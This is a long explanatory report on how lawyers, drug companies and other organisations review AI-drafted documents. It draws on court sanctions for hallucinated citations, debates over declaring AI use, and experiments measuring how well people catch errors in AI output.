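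A violation of Rule 11 does not always lead to a penalty. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a lawyer admitted filing cases he had found with AI and had not checked, one of which was invented. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that the judge found a violation but imposed no sanction, because sanctions are discretionary and must go no further than deterrence requires. A magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must also find bad faith before imposing sanctions. Judge Failla held that deliberately avoiding the truth counts as bad faith, which covers a lawyer who knows that AI invents cases and chooses not to check.

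The decisions in the table are all from 2026. The description of the errors in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* comes from Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026), and the amount of the fine comes from Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026).

| Decision | What the court found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
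| *Mercante v. Tarzia* | One invented case; the lawyer admitted not checking | Violation of Rule 11, no sanction |
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Two invented cases and a false quotation; the lawyer apologised | Public admonishment |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (Gorenstein's case) | Numerous invented cases in two briefs; no coherent explanation | $2,500 |
| *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* | About half the cited cases did not exist or carried the wrong court's name | $5,000 |
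| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements; the lawyers defied the court's order | $15,000 for each lawyer, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | Invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases; the lawyers blamed typing errors | Monetary sanctions and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | False citations in three filings, despite warnings | Default judgment against the client; $38,877.59 from the lawyer |

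The severity of the penalty depends only partly on the number of errors. The opening brief in *LNU* contained two invented cases and two false quotations, far fewer than the filings in *Perez-Castillo*, yet the lawyers were suspended. They had first called the inventions "typographical errors", and one of them then told the judges three times that AI had not been used. The Ninth Circuit indicated that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty. It expects a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a filing to tell the court and the other side at once, and to explain what kind of error it is and how it arose.

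### When the other side misses the errors too

Opposing counsel has a strong motive to find false citations, but cannot be relied on to do so. In *Dec v. Mullin* (FindLaw), a Polish immigrant's appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided on 30 March 2026, her lawyer's brief cited two cases and a quotation that do not exist. The government's lawyers did not notice, which the judges wrote "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The government's brief in *LNU* had not flagged the false citations either.

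This is only a reproach. Mondaq notes that the Seventh Circuit did not formally require lawyers to audit an opponent's brief. A lawyer who does so may now be paid for it, as MacMull was, but he had to apply for the fee, which came sixteen months after he reported the errors.

Dec's lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found the denial plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. If she was right, an invented case can spread from brief to brief through ordinary copying. In *LNU*, the same nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland" had appeared in two of the firm's briefs. Lawyers therefore still need to check text they reuse, even when it comes from a document that a court has already accepted.

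The best-known count of such cases is a crowd-sourced database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had reached 1,870 cases by 11 August 2026. The database can show that the problem is widespread, and it gives lawyers and judges examples to learn from. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the count cannot be used to work out how often they contain errors. A rising total also does not prove that lawyers are becoming more careless, because more people may be using AI, looking for false citations or reporting them.

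The count probably also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a case does not exist, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case does not support the sentence that cites it. The count cannot include errors that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed.

### Should lawyers have to declare that they used AI?

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published an interim report on this question in February 2026 and its final report on 29 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The final report makes 15 recommendations, which are not yet rules.

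The Civil Justice Council recommends no declaration of AI use for documents that set out a claim, a defence or a legal argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the Council instead wants the court rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for the document. This resembles the EU's exception for published text, which needs no label if it has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

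The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, gives several examples of courts that require declarations about AI use. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a disclosure on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires the filer to identify which parts AI generated and with what tool, and to certify that every citation is accurate. In New South Wales, the author of AI-assisted written submissions must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

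A declaration that AI was used can alert a judge to check a document more carefully. The Council saw some value in requiring one from people who represent themselves, since they have no professional regulator, though it noted that they might ignore the requirement. It was unconvinced that lawyers should have to make one. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to tell when someone has used it. A rule would also have to specify which uses count (spell-checking, research or drafting) and could lead to disputes and delay. Most consultation respondents agreed that lawyers' own drafting needed no extra rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026).

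The American cases mostly support the Council. In *LNU*, the firm said it had banned AI, but its lawyers eventually accepted that the unlicensed writers had probably used it anyway. A signer who relied on such a ban could have made a false declaration in good faith. In *Dec*, a declaration would not have helped if the lawyer really had copied the passage by hand.

Certifying that someone has checked each citation is more useful than disclosing AI use, because it concerns the review. It may make a careless lawyer stop before signing, but a lawyer can still sign without having checked. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* swore that she checks citations by hand against legal databases, and Gorenstein found that she obviously had not done so in that case.

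### Stricter rules for witnesses

Witness statements are treated differently because a court wants the witness's own recollection in the witness's own words. The Council recommends that factual witnesses declare that AI "has not generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). The interim proposal covered only generating content. Statements that lawyers sign for procedural or interim purposes would be exempt.

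"Influenced" is a broad word. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who has an AI assistant turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might emphasise some events over others or make a causal claim sound stronger. Checking the finished text for errors would not solve this, because the account could be partly the assistant's even if every sentence were true.

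An English judge faced this problem in *Godwin v Godwin* (2026). Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* reports that two witnesses had used ChatGPT on their statements and said it was for grammar, spelling and "presentation". They said they had written the first drafts themselves, but they did not give those drafts to the court. The judge could not be sure whose words the statements contained and gave them less weight.

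Expert witnesses could still use AI under the Council's recommendations. If AI generated or influenced the substance of their report, they would have to declare this and explain their method in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence.

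## Why do users and reviewers disagree about what is enough?

In December 2025 an Illinois judge penalised a law firm and one of its partners over a motion that misstated the legal authorities it cited, even though several partners had worked on it. The order, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), records what the drafter and the signer each expected of the other.

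The firm, Goldberg Segalla, was defending the housing authority, which had lost a $24 million verdict over two children's exposure to lead paint. Danielle Malaty, a partner, drafted parts of a motion attacking the verdict. She used ChatGPT for the research and did not read the cases it gave her. She expected her work to go through several layers of review before filing. Larry Mason, the lead counsel, gave the finished draft what he called "a final look-through", in which he looked for typos and checked statements about what had happened at the trial. He told the judge that nobody, himself included, had expected him to check the more than 58 cases it cited. He relied on a colleague who helped lead the firm's appellate group for the law.

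One of the cases the motion cited, *Mack v. Anderson*, did not exist. In fourteen places, the motion cited cases for points they did not support. For example, it claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved cutting an excessive award in a case where the court had refused to cut a $12 million verdict. Two earlier filings in the same lawsuit contained similar errors. The firm blamed AI for only two invented cases across the three documents and never explained the other errors, so some may have been human mistakes. Reading the cases would have revealed both kinds of error.

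Judge Thomas Cushing ordered the firm to pay the other side's lawyers $49,500 and Mason to pay them $10,000. Malaty, whom the firm had fired, paid nothing in this case because the Illinois rule applies only to the person who signs. The penalties also reflected what happened eight weeks after the other side exposed *Mack*, when Mason told the judge three times that it was the only bad citation.

Cushing held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the trial's central dispute. He did not decide whether Mason should have read all 58 cases. The Sixth Circuit's rule in *Whiting* is stricter, requiring a lawyer to personally read every citation. Judges agree that somebody must read the cases, but they do not entirely agree on how much of the reading the signer must do.

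A similar misunderstanding had already led to a penalty in Massachusetts. In *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), the judge could not find cases that the plaintiff's lawyer had cited on wrongful death, according to McLane Middleton's *Fake News In Court*. An associate and two recent law graduates had drafted the papers, and the associate had used an AI system. According to the judge's account, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2000 Sanction in Another AI Hallucinated Citation Case*, the supervising lawyer had read the drafts "for style, grammar and flow" and did not know whether anyone had checked the citations. He trusted the associate because he had seen no problems in her earlier work. The judge believed him but still fined him $2,000.

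### Four activities called review

Mason and the Massachusetts lawyer could both truthfully have said that they reviewed the documents. "Review" can mean reading a text, editing it, checking it against its sources or approving it, and a person can do one of these conscientiously without doing the others. In *Jordan*, the drafter needed somebody to check the sources, but the signer edited the text instead.

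People who write software with AI also use the word "test" loosely. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' descriptions of how they validated AI-written code. About 53% ran the code and saw no errors, 23% inspected its output, and only 19% read the code itself (one person could do several of these). Code that runs can still calculate the wrong thing, just as a well-written brief can misstate the law. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers, "double-checking" covered inspecting the output by hand, comparing it with outside sources, and leaving the final decision to a human, which need not involve any checking.

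Some checks do not use the source. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes one student who went back to the original sources and another who treated agreement between different AI responses as a form of checking. If a teacher asked, both would probably say they had verified their work. The second student's answer would be much weaker evidence that the work is accurate, because two AI responses can agree and both be wrong.

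Even a full check against the sources may not satisfy the person who receives the document. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have engaged with the evidence or the research. An in-house reviewer who has confirmed each citation may consider the job done when the judge expected a lawyer to have thought through the argument.

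### Leaving the check to someone else

Malaty relied on later reviewers, and Mason relied on earlier ones. Each decision was fairly reasonable on its own, since large firms divide up work because no partner can do all of it. But each treated the other's involvement as a reason to do less, and neither asked who would open the cases.

The firm's rules on AI made this worse. It prohibited AI use without prior approval until 12 March 2025, when it began requiring lawyers who used AI to review the output meticulously. The firm filed the motion five days later. Mason told the judge that, because of the firm's ban, he had no reason to suspect a nonexistent case. A reviewer who believes nobody has used AI will not look for the errors AI makes.

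The same thing can happen between opponents, and between lawyers and the court. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a divorced couple's dog, one side cited cases that do not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that the other side's lawyer missed the error and put the same cases into a proposed order. A court commissioner signed it, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*. The appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases. It upheld the order anyway, because the appealing side had submitted the false citations itself and so had lost the right to complain about them.

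Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* calls the case proof of what happens when everyone assumes someone else checked. That is plausible, though haste would have produced the same order. Either way, each person who passed the citations on made them look more trustworthy to the next. The appeals court said both the parties and the court must verify the citations in every order.

### What the reviewer of an AI draft does not know

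A medical writer who has spent weeks on a clinical study report knows which results mattered, where the trial's protocol was ambiguous and why certain numbers look odd. Joshua Kim made this point in a 2026 conference talk summarised in AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*. When AI writes the draft, the reviewer has to reconstruct this knowledge, a task that existing quality-control procedures were not designed for. The user expects a short review because the draft took minutes, but the reviewer may need longer than before because nobody in the company has yet worked through the data. Kim offered no measurements, but the account fits Merck's figures, which show people still spending 80 hours on a draft that takes five minutes to generate.

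Lack of knowledge can also stop people from checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users who did not verify AI output mostly seemed to lack expertise in the subject. They could not easily judge an answer, so they accepted it. Organisations that use AI to cover gaps in their staff's knowledge, as Purolea did with drug regulation, therefore have nobody able to review the result.

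Kim also pointed out that language models do not hedge when unsure, as human writers do, so reviewers lose a familiar cue. An editor may therefore see no reason to stop and check anything in an AI draft, and may sincerely report that it looked clean.

*Mack v. Anderson* shows how little warning a reviewer may get. The motion stated flatly that "the Supreme Court" had allowed the kind of evidence the housing authority wanted. The only clue was that the citation was to the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court, a lower court. A lawyer reading for law might have noticed the mismatch, but Mason was reading for typing errors and trial facts. He said he had deliberately stayed away from that part of the law because he "kept losing that one".

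Some people check AI output only when something seems wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed American adults for Google and the Ad Council. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they checked if a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this could lead people to skip verification when the only errors are hard to spot.

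### How sure is sure enough?

Two people can agree on what a check involves but disagree about how much checking is enough. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of users said they always verified AI output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Their decisions depended on the stakes, their experience with the tool and their knowledge of the subject. A user who has had fifty good drafts from a system will want a different amount of checking from a reviewer who is seeing its work for the first time, even for the same page.

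Responsibility also affects how much checking people consider enough. One person in Kelley and colleagues' survey always checked the answers because they were responsible for the results. Another had checked at first but came to trust the answers after long use. If the first person reviews the second person's drafts, they will argue about whether the drafts are ready, and more information about the tool may not settle it. Kim observed that members of the same team disagree about what counts as "confident enough", even when the software flags uncertainty in its output.

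In *Jordan*, the lawyer and the judge also weighed errors differently. Mason repeatedly pointed out that one case out of more than 50 was false, and called it "just an extra". By that count, the motion was about 98% right before the other errors came to light, but the percentage treats every citation alike, and a judge may rely on just one. Cushing considered how the motion used the false case, which it offered as Supreme Court authority on the main dispute about evidence, with a $24 million verdict at stake.

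The Medicine Maker's *Addressing the Regulatory Documentation Bottleneck to Transform Drug Approvals* notes that medical writing lacks industry-standard metrics for document quality, and that most organisations rely on layers of review instead. Drug companies therefore have no agreed measure to settle a disagreement between a user who thinks a draft is good enough and a reviewer who doesn't. They usually add another reviewer, whose standard differs from both.

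### What a signature shows

A judge or a regulator's assessor usually sees a finished document and a signature, which looks the same whether or not the signer checked the cases cited. The lawyers on Mason's team sent completed documents to his assistant, who filed them from a template that already contained his electronic signature. Social Law Library's *Glenn Wilder and others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College* recounts a Wyoming case in which two lawyers "affixed their e-signature" to AI-drafted motions without looking at them before filing. Eight of the nine cases cited in those motions did not exist. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Will Not Be Tolerated* (2025) reports that the two lawyers were fined $1,000 each and the colleague who had used the AI was fined $3,000.

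A reviewer who receives a signed document may assume that the signer checked the sources, while the signer may mean only that the document is final and that the right people have dealt with it. Cushing suggested that the lawyer who did or actively supervised the work should sign. That would make this misunderstanding less likely, although Malaty had done the work and had not read the cases either.

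In drug regulation the assessor may know even less about the review. According to Frost & Sullivan's *How Leading Global Pharma Embraces AI to Automate Regulatory and Medical Documents*, the FDA does not regulate how a company writes its submissions, but expects the documents to be clear, accurate and reliable. An assessor who finds no errors in a sample of pages therefore cannot tell whether the report was carefully checked or those pages just happened to be correct. RAPS's *Get ready to use GenAI in drug development* reports advice that companies should be able to identify which parts of a document AI wrote and a human reviewed. If assessors could see this, they would have a better idea of where to look.

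### What surveys have measured

The following surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover related questions, but none measures the gap between what users, in-house reviewers and receiving reviewers expect.

| Survey | Who answered | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 1,503 US adults, May 2025 | 75% of those who described their habits check AI output at least sometimes; 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources |
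| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields | 47% place final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work on the individual professional |
| RAPS and PwC | More than 660 people in drug, device and other organisations, including regulatory agencies | Trust in the technology is among the main barriers to adoption |
| EMARKETER | 40 drug-marketing and review staff | 65% are wary of using AI to create regulatory filings, but half trust it to review regulatory materials |
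| LawSites | 112 US federal judges | More than 60% have used generative AI in their judicial work |

Thomson Reuters, which published the *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), sells AI tools to these professions. The report's sample size is from LegalTech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). The survey behind *Potential to performance* (2025) included both companies and regulators and could have compared them, but it was about investment and adoption. The striking figures in EMARKETER's *Majority of pharma marketers are skeptical about using AI* come from very few people. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) covers the judges' own use of AI, not what they expect of lawyers.

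The evidence that users, in-house reviewers and assessors disagree comes mainly from court cases and practitioners' accounts. Court cases are a skewed sample because harmless misunderstandings rarely reach a judge. Researchers could test for disagreement directly, and fairly simply, by showing all three groups the same AI-assisted document and asking each group which checks it thinks somebody has already done.

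### Should review shrink as a tool proves reliable?

Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers should check an AI tool's output less closely once the tool has a good record. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, says that they sometimes can. Under its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), quoted in Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

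There is a good case for this approach because reviewers have limited time, and an hour spent confirming routine text is an hour they cannot spend on a difficult conclusion. Testing a sample also produces an error rate, which a signature does not. If a rule requires more reading than anyone can do, people will sign without reading, as they did in Wyoming. Kim's talk adds the commercial argument that applying the old manual review to every AI draft uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

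The FDA's Purolea letter says the quality unit must review and clear "any output", which allows no such exemption. The letter doesn't specify how deep the review must be, so a company could perhaps spend less time on some documents. But the company could not leave most outputs unread, as the lawyer in the ABA's example may.

Opponents of reducing review for reliable AI tools can point out that these tools still make errors, and that average accuracy does not show where the errors are. pharmaphorum's *Balancing efficiency with risks* reports a supplier's test in which AI-generated content from 100 studies was 96% factually accurate, comparable to human writers. If that means 96% of factual statements were correct, a report with 500 factual statements would contain about 20 false ones. The comparison with human writers is also a weak argument for less review, because companies review human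 drafts too, and at most it supports reviewing AI drafts as thoroughly as human ones.

Past experience can also mislead. The ABA opinion says that a tool designed for legal work may need less verification, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar adopted the same language, which an article in the National Law Review calls "wrong". The supervisor in *Smith v. Farwell* relied on this kind of experience, but with a person rather than a tool. Experience is good evidence only if somebody checked the earlier work, because unnoticed errors leave the record looking perfect. The ABA's contract example avoids this problem because the lawyer has read the sample.

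The ABA opinion is stricter about court filings. In a passage that Cushing's order quotes, it requires lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court, including the analysis and citations, and to correct errors such as a failure to include controlling authority. A tested tool might therefore justify reading fewer contracts for a client, but a lawyer must still read the citations in a brief. This distinction seems sensible, because a court acts on what it receives and mistakes also burden the other side. In *Jordan*, the children's lawyer spent 59.5 hours exposing the errors.

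A short review saves the user time, but the reviewer takes the blame if it misses something. In the case of Malaty and Mason, for example, the drafter paid nothing and the signer paid $10,000. Reviewers who ask for more time than users think necessary may simply be responding to this risk. A drug company that allowed lighter review might therefore still not get it from its quality unit, whose staff can be held responsible for what they miss.

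The earlier National Law Review article on the FDA suggests that the agency could change the incentives by setting up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools, as it has done for certain tools used in drug development. A reviewer could then cite the agency's assessment to justify checking less. The assessment would have to cover the particular use, and somebody would have to repeat it when the vendor changed the model.

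### A policy, a procedure and a record

Organisations often answer questions about review with a sentence like "AI-generated outputs are subject to human review." An article on Mondaq uses a similar sentence to separate three things that people call a control:

- The stated control is what a policy or contract promises will happen.
- The operating control is the mechanism that makes it happen, such as a trained reviewer with enough time, the source documents and the power to reject the draft.
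- The evidence of operation is the record showing that the mechanism worked in a particular case.

The sentence about human review only states that a control exists. It would be true whether the reviewer did the two-minute scroll or the 80-hour comparison with the tables. It may be true even if most outputs never reach a person, since it does not specify which ones do. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not simply on appointing competent people. Laws can be just as vague. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes research that found legal requirements for human oversight leave AI providers a lot of room for interpretation.

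The Mondaq article lists eight elements that an operating control needs. The table applies them to the motion in *Jordan*.

| Element | Question for the organisation | What happened in *Jordan* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets off the check? | Malaty told nobody that the cases needed reading |
| Actor | Who does it? | Malaty expected the other partners to; Mason relied on the team |
| Information | What does the reviewer receive? | A client-ready draft |
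| Authority | Can the reviewer stop or change the document? | Yes, as lead counsel |
| Timing | Does the check come before the document takes effect? | Mason planned to read the cases when preparing for oral argument, after filing |
| Evidence | What record remains? | An electronic signature from a template |
| Response | What happens when someone finds an error? | The firm admitted to one fake case but had not disclosed the other errors eight weeks later |
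| Feedback | Does the organisation learn from it? | The firm retrained its lawyers on AI |

Mason had enough authority, so a more senior reviewer would not have helped. The firm needed to name the person who would read the cases before filing and tell that person which parts came from ChatGPT.

A written policy can still be useful to the organisation that wrote it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, a judge removed three partners of the firm Butler Snow from a lawsuit over hallucinated legal citations. According to the Mondaq report on AI hallucinations, the judge spared the firm because its policy banned using AI-generated content without a practice group leader's approval. One of the three partners was a practice group co-leader. Goldberg Segalla also had a policy, but it accepted responsibility and asked that any fine fall on the firm. If a policy alone can protect an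 organisation, the organisation has less reason to pay for a review procedure and a record of reviews.

Even elaborate policies may not show which part of a review failed. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a filing with AI hallucinations, which opposing counsel had found. The firm's letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, says that its lawyers had not followed its comprehensive AI policies and that a separate process for reviewing citations had not caught the errors. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) says that the firm did not properly review the citations. A reviewer who opened each case and missed the problem needs different help from one who never opened them, and only a record of the review would distinguish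 the two.

A review record can be short. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, recommends that a named tutor check each item before students see it, and that the course team log the time spent and the changes made. If the time per item falls from forty minutes to four, the team can ask why before students find any mistakes.

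## How well do people catch errors in AI output?

Logs can record how long someone spent reviewing a document, but not how many of its errors they found. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know where all the errors are, so they usually insert them themselves. In the largest recent experiment of this kind, people caught about four in five errors that they could spot by comparing two numbers, but fewer than a third of those that required understanding the subject.

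### Checking figures from company reports

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse-gas figures from corporate reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the claim as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its value chain.) The rules for what counted as a valid figure stayed at the bottom of the screen.

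The researchers wrote the claims by hand instead of using real AI output, imitating mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. This let them control where the errors were, and they could score every answer because experts had already established the right values.

Beck and colleagues varied three things at random:

- The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim, while the others only had to reject it.
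- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The scores come from the other seven tables, four with wrong claims and three with correct ones. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, such as a number with two digits swapped, and about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to a different year or scope. They caught 31% of claims that broke a rule shown on the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. In a clinical study report, the easier errors would resemble writing "11 hours" when the table gives 7. The harder ones are more like the false dose effect in the Takeda drafts, which a reviewer can recognise only by understanding what the numbers mean.

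Participants judged about two thirds of the scored claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim without looking at the tables would have scored 57%.

Participants who had to type in the right value let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The requirement could still be a poor choice for reviewing a formal submission, where a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary query. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the claims and others correct them. A company could do something similar by letting reviewers flag a doubtful sentence without having to rewrite it.

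The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants may already have been doing their best, or the sum may have been too small. Whether the first three claims were right or wrong also had no clear effect on how people judged the rest.

Attitudes to AI mattered more, although the researchers had surveyed only 1,230 participants about them, a week earlier. People with favourable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were still more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, because researchers can't assign attitudes at random. The design also gave sceptics an advantage, because more than half of the scored claims were wrong. In a draft that is 96% accurate, the same scepticism might mostly produce false alarms.

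### How this differs from professional review

The participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and they were given three screens of instructions and two examples. A professional reviewer should be better at catching errors that take subject knowledge to spot, and also has a job and a reputation to protect.

In other ways the experiment was easier than reviewing a document. Participants checked one number at a time, with the source table right next to the claim. Someone who reviews a clinical study report has to find the right table and decide which of thousands of statements to check. Participants also didn't have to notice omissions, because they only judged claims they were shown.

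The study had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions made people less accurate.

### What professionals miss

In a small experiment closer to ordinary document review, Biro and colleagues asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors in some of the drafts. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which suggests that only about 20 took part. So small a sample leaves the exact rate uncertain, but the participants were qualified and were reading short texts in their own field.

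Professionals can also leave an error in place when the evidence against it is in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so the suggested mark was always wrong by three points. The teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair one on average.

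The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. When the suggested mark was too low, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label. When it was too high, the label made no clear difference. Most of the remaining error was present even when teachers believed a colleague had suggested the mark, so distrusting AI would not have been enough to remove it. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the study cannot show how far their marks would have been from the fair mark without one.

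The extra deference to AI appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but an organisation has no reason to assume from them that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

Experience in the subject helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

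### When people reject correct output

Reviewers also mistake correct claims for errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one claim about the phone company BlackBerry was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A reviewer who changed such a figure in a real report would have introduced an error.

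In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people judged whether statements were true or false. Participants who saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true did better than those who didn't. But when the system was confident, they would have done better still by following it. They overestimated their own judgement rather than particularly distrusting the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this only slightly affected the quality of their judgement. The same person can therefore check less carefully and still reject too many correct answers.

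The best arrangement in this experiment was to accept the AI's confident answers automatically and have people judge the uncertain ones. This did better than leaving everything to the AI system, which used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, human judgement would add almost nothing on this task. Their method needs a reliable probability for each answer, but drafting tools do not normally attach one to each sentence of a report. A true-or-false test also does not cover omissions or weak reasoning.

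*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments across a range of tasks. People with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a human reviewer to a good system can therefore make some results worse, especially if the reviewer knows less about the subject than the system does.

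### Why reviewers miss errors

People pay less attention when errors are rare, but these experiments hardly test this because their error rates were so high. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven scored claims were wrong, and in Dratsch's study, radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors from tools that are usually right than they did in these experiments.

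Participants in Beck and colleagues' study did not become less careful after seeing three correct claims at the start, but the task took only about ten minutes. Stein is concerned with habits that form over months or years. He cites aviation research in which pilots with more automation flew better and had a lower mental workload, but watched their main instruments less closely.

Reviewers may also take the absence of a warning from the machine as evidence that nothing is wrong. The experiments with emissions figures, marks and mammograms do not measure this mistake, because participants had to judge every item. To measure it, researchers would have to give reviewers a long document with only some of its errors flagged and count how many of the unflagged errors they found.

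Another mechanism is anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. Goulas and colleagues think this happened with the suggested mark of 5. A full draft may be a stronger anchor than a single number because it also sets the topics and their order. Stein warns that once an AI system has framed the likely issue, reviewers may search less widely for others.

A list of alternatives does not necessarily solve this. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

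- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

When the AI listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was right. When it gave a single diagnosis that was wrong, they chose it 25% to 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. Each format included only a handful of wrong diagnoses, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

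Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's probably helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Stein cites clinical studies in which doctors changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice. Intending to resist bad advice also offers limited protection. In one flight simulator study he describes, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

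Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most when they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. If an AI system is usually right, delaying its advice may cause more errors than it prevents.

People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for document review because the claims that take longest to check, such as a conclusion drawn from several tables, are often the most important.

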